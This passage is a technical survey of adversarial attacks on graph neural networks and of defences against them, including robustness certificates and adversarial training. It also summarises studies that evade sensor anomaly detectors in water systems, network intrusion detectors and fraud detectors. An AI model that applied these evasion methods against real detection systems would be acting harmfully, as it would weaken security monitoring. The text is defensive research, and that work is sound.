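The study grouped 49 published defences by method and selected seven before running any experiments. Three were GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and the soft median. The other four were SVD-GCN, which simplifies the adjacency matrix; ProGNN, which learns a new graph during training; RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution; and GRAND, which randomly drops nodes' features during training. The comparison favoured the defences in one respect, because the researchers first tuned each one to resist adaptive attacks better without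 losing accuracy on the clean graph, though they also tuned the undefended GCN.

The tests used five random splits of Cora-ML and CiteSeer. For attacks on the whole test set, the attacker could change up to 15 per cent of all links. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers chose 120 targets per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and allowed changes of up to twice the target's degree. At each budget they kept the result of the strongest attack.

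Each defence needed its own changes to the attack:

- For GCN-Jaccard, the attack only considers links that the filter would keep. A first working version took about half an hour to develop.
- For GNNGuard, the attack computes gradients for all links, including those below the similarity threshold. Otherwise it would get no information about how to bring a link above the threshold.
- For the soft median, the attack computes each node's distance from the median of every neighbourhood, so that it can also judge links that do not exist yet.
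- For SVD-GCN, the attack prefers links that will survive the simplification of the adjacency matrix, especially links to nodes with many connections.

To compare results over all budgets, the researchers plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links. Adaptive attacks reduced the area by 40 per cent on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85 per cent of cases. This is a relative fall in area, not a 40-point fall in accuracy.

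Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers had reported. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy on Cora-ML falling to 24 per cent in one of the whole-graph tests and 9 per cent in the other. The defences could be weaker still, because each faced adaptive attacks from only one team, whereas many researchers have developed attacks on the GCN.

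The strongest attacks on GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median removed an unusually large number of links. A similarity filter can remove a bad link but cannot restore a missing good one. Removing links also helps an attacker who works through neighbours because, like excessive filtering, it gives each remaining input more weight.

SVD-GCN has a further weakness against distant attackers. Its simplified adjacency matrix is dense, with small weights between many nodes that share no link in the original graph. The original graph's hop limit no longer applies, so a defence meant to remove harmful links can let attacker nodes affect a target that was previously too far away.

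The study's altered graphs are available as a quick test for new defences. If one of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence is not robust. Passing the test proves much less, since even SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it.

These experiments provide little evidence about feature attacks. Six of the seven defences were not designed to resist feature changes. SVD-GCN also simplifies the feature table, but preliminary tests showed no considerable benefit, even against feature attacks designed for another model. The experiments on single targets also leave the effect of distance unclear, because the most effective attack tried each possible link change at the target or one of its direct neighbours, so the success rates combine direct and indirect changes.

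### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training finds a change to the graph that increases the training loss, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss under that change. This should protect against changes at any distance from the target, provided that training includes them. In an ordinary GCN, however, training cannot alter the graph factor, so it cannot reduce the weight of one suspicious neighbour. It can still make the network less sensitive to particular words or increase the target's margin.

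This limitation may explain why adversarial training against link changes has worked poorly for GCNs. The 2022 re-tests excluded it, partly because its reported gains came from additional methods such as self-training on an earlier model's predictions. Self-training was also the source of the false robustness that Gosch and colleagues described. According to Foth and colleagues, Gosch and colleagues also found that adversarial training works considerably better if the network can learn how to combine neighbours instead of using fixed weights.

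Foth and colleagues then compared a GCN with Graphormer on the fake-news datasets. They used a form of adversarial training that requires less computation. It processes each batch of graphs several times and updates both the attack and the network's weights each time. The GCN gained little robustness. Graphormer, one of the least robust models under ordinary training, became much more robust and beat the adversarially trained GCN by a wide margin. Flexible attention can therefore make a network less or more robust, depending on whether the network has learned to use it under attack. The attacks in these tests added users rather than altering the features of distant nodes.

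Mafi and colleagues developed an adversarial training method for feature changes called SepAT. Ordinary adversarial training has to search for a damaging change at every step, which is slow. SepAT instead uses the closed-form solution for the whole graph from their separation principle. If ΔX is this change, SepAT adds to the usual loss a penalty proportional to

Σ_u ( ‖f(X + ΔX)_u − f(X)_u‖² + ‖f(X − ΔX)_u − f(X)_u‖² ),

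where the sum covers the labelled nodes and f gives the network's outputs. The penalty includes both signs because a ReLU responds differently to an increase and a decrease. Simply making the weights smaller would not help, since this shrinks the margins by the same factor as the attack's effect. Mafi and colleagues increase the size of ΔX gradually over the first 50 rounds of training, because starting at full size made training unstable.

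The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack is SepAttack with a total change of length 10, using whichever sign does more damage.

| Dataset | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, SepAT | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

On Cora, SepAT raised accuracy under attack by 25.3 points and lowered it by half a point on the clean graph, but the attack still halved the network's accuracy. On PubMed, accuracy rose by 2.0 points under attack and fell by 2.2 points on the clean graph.

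The baseline for Cora needs some caution, because in another experiment by Mafi and colleagues the same attack at the same size left an undefended GCN with 65.4 per cent accuracy rather than 16.0. The two experiments used different data splits, but accuracy on the clean graph was almost the same, so the split alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The scale of the features might explain it. A change of length 10 spread over Cora's 2,708 papers is about 0.19 per paper, which is small compared with the length of an average paper's binary feature vector, about 4.2. If each paper's features are first divided by their sum, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments, the vector's length is only about 0.24, and the same change is nearly as large as the original features.

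SepAT also trains against a different perturbation from the one an indirect attacker would use. Its ΔX alters every node, using the feature pattern to which the whole network is most sensitive. An attacker who controls a node two hops from the target would change only that node, choosing the words that best separate two particular classes. SepAT should reduce the effect of those words only to the extent that they overlap with its own pattern.

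Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT only against the attack it was trained on, and they acknowledge that they did not test it against adaptive attacks in other feature directions. Their "worst-case" accuracy is therefore the lower of two results, one for each sign of ΔX. Even a standard attack such as PGD might lower it further, since PGD did more damage than SepAttack to undefended GCNs on both Cora and CiteSeer.

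## Proofs of robustness against nodes the attacker controls

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a stronger one, as the adaptive re-tests of published defences showed. A certificate rules out such a failure within a given budget by proving that no allowed change can alter the class that a particular model assigns to a particular node.

The linearised GCN gives the simplest example. On the path t–a–v, the target's margin was 0.6 and each flipped word at v lowered it by 0.25. If flipping any other word at v lowers the margin by no more than that, two flips leave a margin of at least 0.1, so the target is certified against any two flips at v.

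The worst case is much harder to find in a network with ReLUs. According to *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), exact certification is NP-hard even when the weights are fixed, and exact methods for GNNs only scale to graphs about the size of CiteSeer. Most certificates therefore overestimate the damage an attack can do. A prediction is safe if its margin stays positive even under the overestimate; otherwise, the node may be either robust or vulnerable.

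A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a model that puts every node in the same class has a certificate for every node at any attack budget. Many studies therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

### Limits on word changes in a GCN

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, certified ordinary GCNs against attacks that flip words in the nodes' features, meaning they add or remove them. The attacker may flip up to Q words in total across the target's receptive field, including the target, and up to q words at any one node. Zügner and Günnemann set q to 1 per cent of the vocabulary, about 28 words on Cora-ML.

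The method first computes the lowest and highest input, R and S, that each hidden unit could receive under any permitted attack. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU either passes every input on unchanged or always outputs zero, so it needs no approximation. If R is negative and S positive, the method lets the unit's output take any value between the true ReLU and the straight line from (R, 0) to (S, S). With R = −1 and S = 3, for example, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real unit outputs 0. This turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, whose solution can't be higher than the real network's smallest margin.

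The program also allows fractional changes to words, but Zügner and Günnemann proved that whole flips are always among its best solutions. The certificate therefore also covers fractional changes whose sizes add up to no more than Q in total and q at each node. It does not cover many of Takahashi's attacks, whose small fractional changes can add up to more than Q.

Zügner and Günnemann also tested the worst changes from the relaxed problem on the real GCN. If these changes altered a node's prediction, the node was definitely vulnerable. At any budget, at most 30 per cent of nodes remained undecided. With 12 flips, about two thirds of CiteSeer's nodes and a quarter of Cora-ML's were definitely vulnerable.

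They then trained GCNs to have larger guaranteed margins. The training penalises guaranteed margins below about 2.2 for labelled nodes and below about 0.4 for unlabelled nodes. The table gives the results for Q = 12 as percentages.

| Dataset | Certified nodes, ordinary training | Certified nodes, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust training |
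|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| CiteSeer | 17 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

Robust training barely reduced accuracy on unlabelled nodes, though on PubMed accuracy on the labelled nodes fell from 99 to 90 per cent. The main limitation is the budget of twelve flips. An average paper contains more words than that, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites a whole node.

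The certificate is also stricter than necessary for indirect attacks, because it covers an attacker who makes all 12 flips at the target. The method allows q to differ between nodes, so setting it to zero at the target would give a certificate against indirect attacks alone, but Zügner and Günnemann used the same q for every node.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) later applied abstract interpretation to the same kind of problem. This technique passes a set of possible values through the network instead of one value at a time. Its steps are differentiable, so they can also be used in robust training.

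### Weights that do not amplify changes

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and Lutzeyer (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, studied average rather than worst-case damage. Their measure, expected robustness, is based on the probability that a random input change within a given distance noticeably shifts the network's output. They derived an upper bound on this probability that depends on the weight matrices, both for GCNs and for GIN, another message-passing network. Their defence, GCORN, is a GCN whose weight matrices are nearly orthonormal, meaning that their columns have length close to 1 and are almost perpendicular to each other.

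An orthonormal weight matrix cannot lengthen a change that passes through it, and neither can a ReLU. In a two-layer GCN with exactly orthonormal weights, a feature change of Euclidean length δ at node v therefore moves the gap between two classes at the target by at most

√2 [Â²]_tv δ.

The factor √2 is the distance between two perpendicular columns of length 1. On the path t–a–v, a target t with a margin of 0.6 then keeps its class after up to six feature flips at v or one at a. If a has 98 more neighbours, rewriting all 1,433 features of v changes the margin by at most 0.27, so v cannot change the target's class. However, orthonormal weights also limit the network's scores, so the margins may be smaller even before an attack.

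GCORN restricts only the weights, so a nearby attacker node keeps its large graph factor. A low expected vulnerability also isn't a certificate by itself. If one change in a million causes an error, that expected value is tiny, but an attacker looks for that change. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) also reports certified accuracy, which GCORN improved at every size of feature change tested. Under attacks on links, GCORN beat the other defences in 8 of 12 experiments.

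### Link changes under PageRank-style propagation

When an attacker changes links, the propagation weights change. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, made this manageable by using a network with PageRank-style propagation, similar to APPNP. This network computes scores from each node's own features, and changing links does not affect those scores. The target's margin is therefore an average of fixed numbers, weighted by how often a random walker that keeps restarting at the target visits each node.

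The attacker wants to steer this walker towards nodes that favour the wrong class. The method calculates how much each link change would help the attacker, makes the most useful permitted changes at every node, and repeats until it selects the same changes again. If the only limit is a cap on the number of changes to the links leaving each node, this finds the true worst case, so every node is either certified or shown to be vulnerable.

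The attacker's best changes are also the same for every target, so one run for each ordered pair of classes is enough. Cora-ML has seven classes, so it needs 42 runs. Bojchevski and Günnemann report run times of a few seconds with 10,000 changeable links. Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes the exact problem NP-hard, so they used a relaxation that leaves some nodes undecided.

A higher restart probability r can protect a target from an indirect attacker. Suppose the target and its neighbours each have a margin of 1 from their own features, and the attacker controls every link leaving the neighbours but none leaving the target. The attacker can then direct the walker into a region where every node has a margin of −1. The walker spends a share r of its time at the target, r(1 − r) at the neighbours and (1 − r)² in the attacker's region. With r = 0.15, the target's margin is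 −0.45 and the attack succeeds. With r = 0.5, the margin is 0.5, so the target is certified against this attacker.

In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, raising the restart probability substantially increased the number of certified nodes and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 per cent. Robust training increased the share of certified nodes by up to about 13 per cent, and on CiteSeer it also slightly improved the F1 score, a measure of classification quality. These certificates apply only to models whose scores depend linearly on PageRank, so they don't cover an ordinary GCN. They also assume that the attacker leaves the features unchanged.

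### Voting over random copies of the graph

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN because it uses only the network's predictions. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies the target node in each and takes the most common class. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network's single prediction.

Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.6 and adds none, and the attacker deletes r words. In a share 0.6ʳ of the copies, the noise would have deleted all r words anyway, so the attack makes no difference there. If the leading class has a share p of the votes before the attack, its share afterwards is at least

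(p − (1 − 0.6ʳ)) / 0.6ʳ.

The class keeps its majority if this value exceeds one half. It therefore needs an original vote share above 70 per cent to withstand one deletion, above 82 per cent for two and above 96 per cent for five.

Adding noise to links needs more care because graphs are sparse. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, point out that earlier methods flipped present and absent entries with the same probability. On Cora-ML, a probability of 1 per cent would give each paper about 28 random links, when the average paper has six real ones. They therefore used separate probabilities for deleting and adding links, so that the noise can delete many real links while adding few random ones. The calculation that turns vote shares into a certificate depends on the number of changes but not on the size of the graph.

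Sampling takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method uses a million random copies on Cora-ML and takes up to 25 minutes. The guarantee also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample.

The method does not account for how the network works, so it treats changes far outside the target's receptive field and changes at the target as equally dangerous. It also counts changes to individual features, so covering an attacker who can rewrite any one paper in Cora-ML would require certifying 2,879 feature changes.

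### Cutting the attacker's messages

Scholten and colleagues designed their certificate for an attacker who can set all the features of up to ρ nodes to any values after training, but cannot change links. Takahashi's attacks from a direct neighbour succeeded every time against an ordinary two-layer GCN, so a useful certificate against this attacker requires changing the model.

To prove robustness, Scholten and colleagues classify the target node in many randomly altered copies of the graph. In each copy, every link is deleted with probability p_d, and every node's features are replaced by a fixed learned pattern with probability p_a. The smoothed model outputs the most common prediction across the copies. If no message from an attacker node reaches the target in a copy, the attacker's changes to node features cannot affect the prediction for that copy.

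Let Δ be the probability that at least one of the attacker's messages gets through. The attack can lower the leading class's share of the votes by at most Δ and raise another class's share by at most Δ. The prediction is therefore certified if the leading class is more than 2Δ ahead of the runner-up.

Suppose first that the model only deletes links, each with probability p. A message crosses one link with probability 1 − p and two links in a row with probability (1 − p)², since both must survive. If two separate two-link paths lead to the target, each fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and the message reaches the target unless both fail.

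| Route to the target | Chance that a message arrives | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 − p | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two links in a row | (1 − p)² | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Two separate two-link paths | 1 − (1 − (1 − p)²)² | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

With p = 0.7, proving robustness against a direct neighbour requires a lead of more than 60 percentage points, compared with only 18 for a node two hops away on a single path. A second path raises the latter to about 34 points. The number of paths can matter more than distance, since a node with two separate two-link paths reaches the target more often than a direct neighbour with one link when p is below about 0.38.

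Masking multiplies each of these probabilities by 1 − p_a, because a masked attacker node sends nothing harmful along any route. In one experiment on Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794. With these values, a message from an attacker node with only one path to the target reaches it with probability 0.14 if the node is a direct neighbour and 0.10 if it is two hops away.

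For several attacker nodes, Scholten and colleagues bound Δ by

1 − Π(1 − Δᵢ),

where the product covers the ρ nodes with the highest individual probabilities Δᵢ. Since no lead can exceed 100 points, a certificate is impossible once this bound reaches 0.5. If every available attacker node has only one path to the target, these settings can certify against at most four direct neighbours or six nodes two hops away, even when all the votes agree.

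Certifying against more attacker-controlled nodes requires more noise. If the model only masks nodes, the masking probability p_a must exceed the ρ-th root of 0.5 to certify against ρ of them. Masking 85 per cent of nodes allows a certificate against at most four attacker-controlled nodes. Certifying against ten would require masking more than 93 per cent, which would leave the classifier little information to use.

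For purely indirect attacks, Scholten and colleagues reduced this drawback with a skip connection that always passes the target's own unmasked features to its final scores. This gave a better balance between accuracy and certified robustness against nodes two hops away, but it provides no guarantee against changes to the target itself. The graph attention network in the Cora-ML experiment above used this skip connection and had an accuracy of 79 per cent.

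Scholten and colleagues tested four architectures on nodes held out of training, so that the models could not memorise clean predictions. The attention networks had the best combinations of accuracy and certified robustness. Scholten and colleagues suggest that the GCN's degree-based weights may work poorly when links disappear at random. The method is much faster than the earlier smoothing certificate. In a comparable test on Cora-ML, 2,000 random copies were enough and took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation.

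Removing some links before smoothing also strengthened the certificates. On Cora-ML, cutting the directed links from 15,962 to 14,606 considerably improved certified robustness against nodes two hops away, with accuracy still at 80 per cent. Removing links can increase an attacker's influence in an ordinary GCN, but the interception certificate depends only on the routes by which messages can arrive, so removing links cannot weaken it. However, the certificate assumes that the attacker acts after the links are removed and cannot influence which ones the defender removes.

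This focus on routes also makes the certificate conservative for hubs, because it assumes that any message that arrives can change the prediction, even if an intermediate node averages it with a hundred others. The bound for orthonormal weights accounts for this dilution, and in the example with 98 extra neighbours it ruled out any successful attack from v.

The certificate also requires the defender to know the graph. An attacker who can add links can create any number of new routes, so the defender cannot calculate Δ without knowing where those routes are. Link deletion can provide certificates against added nodes, but only if the defender knows how those nodes connect to the target.

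### One attacker and many targets

The certificates described so far are computed separately for each target, on the assumption that the attacker can use the best attack for each one. This exaggerates the danger to a whole graph, because a real attacker has to choose one altered graph for all targets. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) instead bounds how many predictions a single attack could change.

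Suppose 100 targets form ten clusters of ten, no messages pass between clusters, and controlling one node in a cluster is enough to change the predicted class of any target in it. An attacker who can control any two nodes could change any single prediction, so no target can be certified individually. But two nodes can affect at most 20 targets, so at least 80 predictions survive any single attack, although the defender doesn't know in advance which ones.

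The published method combines individual certificates with the limited reach of message passing, and it works with different architectures and kinds of certificate. Its guarantees for the whole graph are much stronger than those obtained by certifying each target separately. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, because each node can then reach more targets. A graph transformer with global attention has no limit on reach.

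Scholten and colleagues expect that combining the two approaches would improve the results, since an attacker cannot control direct neighbours of every target at once. But a collective certificate doesn't help a defender who cares about one particular account, because the attacker can use the entire budget near it.

### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning attack changes the learned weights, so it can affect a target beyond the network's reach, and a certificate has to cover every model that training could produce. One approach uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how extremely wide networks behave after training. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies it to changed features, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* extends it to changed labels.

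The label certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks, but not for the finite networks people train. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the certificate can handle at most 100 to 200 training labels.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues took a different approach, which works with finite networks of any architecture. They divided the training labels or links into k groups, trained a separate network on each group and combined the networks' predictions by vote. A fixed rule based on the nodes' features assigns each label or link to one group, so changing one label or link can change only one vote. If 501 of 800 networks predict one class and 299 predict another, changing 100 links cannot reverse the result, even if the links are outside the target's receptive field.

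However, dividing a sparse graph leaves each network with very little to learn from. On Cora-ML, splitting the labels into 80 groups reduced a GCN's accuracy from about 79 to 40 per cent. Splitting the links into more than 50 groups left almost no links in each group. The networks then behaved like a classifier that ignores links and is therefore unaffected by changes to them.

This makes a network without links the minimum standard for a certificate against link changes. Such a network scored 74.0 per cent on Cora-ML, compared with 78.8 for an ordinary GCN, and 73.1 per cent on PubMed, compared with 83.7. On CiteSeer it scored higher than the GCN, with 70.4 per cent compared with 67.5. By the same standard, Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that PGNNCert, an earlier certificate based on dividing the graph, was of no practical use against link changes.

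Their own method, ST-GPA, fills the gaps by having each network generate extra training data from its own group. The network first spreads the known labels along the links, then adds its most confident predictions as new labels. To replace missing links, it connects nodes it confidently places in the same class. The groups never exchange information, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote. In a comparison of three architectures, accuracy without an attack rose to about 80 per cent with divided labels, 76 per cent with divided links and 67 per cent with both.

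On a two-class version of Cora-ML small enough for the exact label certificate, ST-GPA had a certified accuracy of 66.5 per cent when the attacker could change 5 per cent of the labels, compared with 68.7 per cent for the exact method. This comparison is uncertain because ST-GPA's results had a standard deviation of 17.8 points between runs. When the attacker could change 10 per cent of the labels, ST-GPA was slightly ahead, with 36.2 per cent compared with 32.6 per cent.

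ST-GPA can certify against label changes on OGB-Arxiv, but generating links takes too long there. Certificates against both kinds of change are barely usable on the smaller citation graphs, where the data can be divided into only about ten groups. The method also depends on homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when 60 per cent of links joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70 per cent did.

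These votes may be more robust than the certificates show. Attacks computed on a single GCN barely affected an ensemble of 800 networks, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues had no attack designed for such an ensemble.

ST-GPA also assumes that all features are clean, and uses them to assign labels and links to groups. It therefore offers no protection against an attacker who changes the features of a node near a labelled node before training. Among these poisoning certificates for node classification, only the one for infinitely wide networks covers that attack.

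## Tests on sensor, fraud and intrusion-detection systems

Most experiments so far use citation networks, where an attacker has little to gain. An indirect attack makes more practical sense when someone controls part of a network but cannot reach the target node, such as a guarded sensor in a water plant. Researchers have tested related attacks on systems that detect sensor anomalies, network intrusions and fraud, but only the sensor study rules out any direct access to the target.

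### Misleading a detector about a protected sensor

Takahashi named sensor networks as an application because their graph is often fixed. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* presents BETA, an attack for this setting. The attacker alters the readings of a few sensors so that a detector misjudges a different, protected sensor, either missing a real anomaly or raising a false alarm.

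The study tested two detectors. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN) learns which sensors behave alike and links each one to those most similar to it. It uses attention to combine the recent readings of linked sensors, then predicts each sensor's next reading. The anomaly score is

(|actual reading − predicted reading| − median error) / interquartile range of the errors,

where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the errors. GDN raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The second detector, TopoGDN, extends GDN by analysing readings over several time scales and adding features that describe the shape of the graph.

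Because the attacker cannot alter the target's actual reading, the attack has to change the model's prediction of it. Suppose readings are scaled between 0 and 1, and the median error and interquartile range are both 0.01. GDN's threshold of 26.42 on one of the datasets then corresponds to an error of 0.27. If a real fault causes an error of 0.30, moving the prediction 0.03 towards the faulty reading hides it. Raising a typical error of 0.01 enough to cause a false alarm takes a much larger shift of about 0.26.

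Two of the datasets come from water-system testbeds. SWaT covers 51 sensors and actuators in a treatment plant, and WADI covers 127 in a distribution network. Both include periods in which researchers attacked the equipment. The third dataset, SJVAir, covers 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California, and its anomalies are bursts of artificial noise.

In the main tests, the attacker controlled five sensors and could change each reading by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector processes 100 readings per sensor at a time, so the attacker could adjust 500 numbers at once. As in Takahashi's experiments, many small changes can add up to a large effect. The attacker knew the learned graph and could query the detector to train a surrogate. The attack also assumes access to all the other sensors' current readings and the target's true state, which is a lot for an intruder to know.

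BETA chooses its five sensors with a tool for explaining GNN predictions, then favours those that are central in the graph. The study compared it with a version of Nettack that changes only readings, and with an attack that replaces the readings of five random sensors. The F1 score in the table combines the share of anomalies the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns give the share of correct decisions about the target.

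| Detector | Dataset | F1, no attack | F1, random | F1, Nettack | F1, BETA | Target correct, no attack | Target correct, BETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | SJVAir | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 86% | 30% |
| GDN | SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 84% | 43% |
| GDN | WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 90% | 68% |
| TopoGDN | SJVAir | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 88% | 45% |
| TopoGDN | SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 89% | 64% |
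| TopoGDN | WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 99% | 74% |

BETA lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.50 for GDN and 0.36 for TopoGDN, which are relative falls of about 57 and 41 per cent. The study reports the falls as 50.45 and 36.07 per cent, but these figures are percentage points. Its conclusion gives a maximum fall of 39.16 per cent, which does not match its tables.

The F1 scores may not be for the target alone. GDN's F1 score on SJVAir before the attack was 0.98, but a detector that is right 86 per cent of the time cannot score above 0.92. If the F1 scores cover other sensors, they could include the altered ones. The last two columns are therefore better evidence of an indirect effect, and the effect they show is still large.

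The random attack caused about three quarters of BETA's average F1 loss on GDN, but only about a fifth on TopoGDN. The conditions were unequal because the random attack could move a reading across its whole range. Tests that replaced one part of BETA at a time with its Nettack counterpart give a fairer comparison. In those tests, the choice of sensors affected the F1 score about twice as much as the method of altering their readings. Takahashi also found that the choice of attacker node had a strong effect.

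Altering a single sensor sometimes made GDN much less accurate. On SJVAir, it reduced correct decisions about the target from 86 to 50 per cent. Altering six sensors reduced them to 25 per cent, and altering every sensor except the target reduced them to 23 per cent. On WADI, altering one sensor reduced them only from 90 to 88 per cent. The differences between the larger attacks are uncertain, because a separate test on SJVAir gives 20 per cent for six sensors. This is lower than the result for all sensors, even though an attacker who controls them all could choose to alter only six.

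The study concludes that protecting the target is "entirely ineffective" if nearby sensors are left unsecured. However, it did not include a direct attack with the same budget, so it cannot show how much protecting the target helped. TopoGDN was also still correct in 74 per cent of its decisions on WADI.

The study also does not report whether the altered sensors set off alarms. GDN normally flags a moment as anomalous if any sensor's score exceeds the threshold, but the study evaluated each sensor separately. An attacker who hid an anomaly at the target might therefore still be caught if the altered sensors triggered an alarm. A change of a tenth of the full range could also be conspicuous on a sensor whose readings usually vary little.

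### Hiding malicious network traffic

An intruder who has taken over a computer wants its malicious traffic to escape detection. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) studies detectors that turn traffic into a graph. Each node is an endpoint (a network address with a port number), and each link is a flow (a record of one communication, with details such as its duration and size). One detector, E-GraphSAGE, adapts GraphSAGE to classify each flow as benign or malicious, so the attacker wants to change how a link is classified instead of a node.

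Venturi and colleagues allowed only changes that an intruder could make by sending traffic. Attackers could use endpoints they already controlled to add benign or malicious flows to random endpoints, or to open communications with endpoints not yet in the graph. They could not delete flows or edit the graph itself.

Venturi and colleagues call these attacks indirect because they add flows without altering the malicious ones. The second detector they tested, LineGraphSAGE, treats each flow as a node and links flows that share an endpoint. The added flows start at the same compromised endpoints as the malicious flows they are meant to hide. Each added flow is therefore a direct neighbour of its target, which makes this a direct injection attack in Jin and colleagues' terms.

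The tests used recorded traffic from CTU-13, a collection of botnet activity, and TON-IoT, which covers several kinds of attack on connected devices. Adding one benign flow from each compromised endpoint let most malicious CTU-13 traffic evade E-GraphSAGE. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but in most cases it detected fewer than half of the malicious flows once attackers added more than five benign flows per endpoint.

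Calling the budget "one flow" is misleading, because the attack adds one flow from each compromised endpoint. The test graph for the Neris botnet has 13,755 compromised endpoints, so the attack adds 13,755 flows in a graph of about 474,000. Each port counts as a separate endpoint, so these endpoints may belong to far fewer machines. Adding benign flows had almost no effect on the detection of denial-of-service attacks in TON-IoT, which involved only 202 compromised endpoints.

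Adding new nodes was much less effective. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced E-GraphSAGE's detection rate only when attackers added more than 100 nodes. In the earlier study, detection approached zero for almost every kind of attack when attackers added 1,000 nodes and 20 flows to each, or 20,000 flows in total. Adding nodes may be less effective because it involves fewer compromised endpoints. With 100 new nodes and five flows to each, at most 500 endpoints send extra traffic, fewer than 4 per cent of those in the Neris graph, whereas the other attack adds a flow at every one.

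For some botnets and attacks, detection first fell as malicious flows accumulated, then rose because the larger pattern was easier to recognise.

Galli and colleagues then used adversarial training to make E-GraphSAGE more robust. They first trained it on ordinary traffic, then gradually added copies of benign flows reassigned to endpoints with few connections. The largest reported improvement was for the Menti botnet, whose average detection rate when attackers added benign flows rose from 2.7 per cent with ordinary training to 92.6 per cent with adversarial training. The average F1 score on clean traffic also rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT.

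Gains were also substantial for several other threats, but no adversarially trained detector was perfect. The added training flows resemble the benign flows used in the strongest attack, and Galli and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. The re-tests of published defences showed that such robustness can shrink considerably under an adaptive attack.

Neither study measures indirect attacks through altered features. Venturi and colleagues did alter the malicious flows' own features, and both GNN-based detectors barely lost accuracy, while a conventional detector's average detection rate on CTU-13 fell to about 10 per cent. But the alterations were fixed increases in duration, bytes and packets, taken from earlier work on conventional detectors. Alterations designed for GNNs might reduce accuracy more.

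### Groups of fraudsters

Fraudsters who work together may control many accounts, reviews or claims. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups that add new nodes so that a detector classifies their existing fraudulent nodes as benign. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels, and trains a surrogate model. The detector's weights stay fixed.

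Choi and colleagues' attack, MonTi, generates all the new nodes and links together. Every new node links to at least one target, and its other links may go to targets, nearby nodes or other new nodes. The attack is therefore only partly indirect, and they do not report separate results for targets without a direct link to a new node.

The tests used three graphs. GossipCop-S has 16,488 news articles, with links between articles that the same users shared. YelpChi has 45,900 reviews, and LifeIns has 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company. The table gives the percentage of fraudulent targets that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after an attack computed on a GCN.

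| Dataset | CARE-GNN, before | CARE-GNN, after | PC-GNN, before | PC-GNN, after | GAGA, before | GAGA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 48.0 | 88.4 | 55.6 | 89.4 | 21.7 | 41.3 |
| YelpChi | 29.8 | 55.6 | 59.1 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| LifeIns | 16.4 | 18.6 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 15.7 | 27.3 |

PC-GNN missed 59 per cent of the fake reviews before the attack and 94 per cent afterwards, so the attack added 35 percentage points. The detectors resisted the attack much better on insurance claims, but an ordinary GCN's miss rate on the same claims rose from 28 to 99 per cent when the surrogate was also a GCN.

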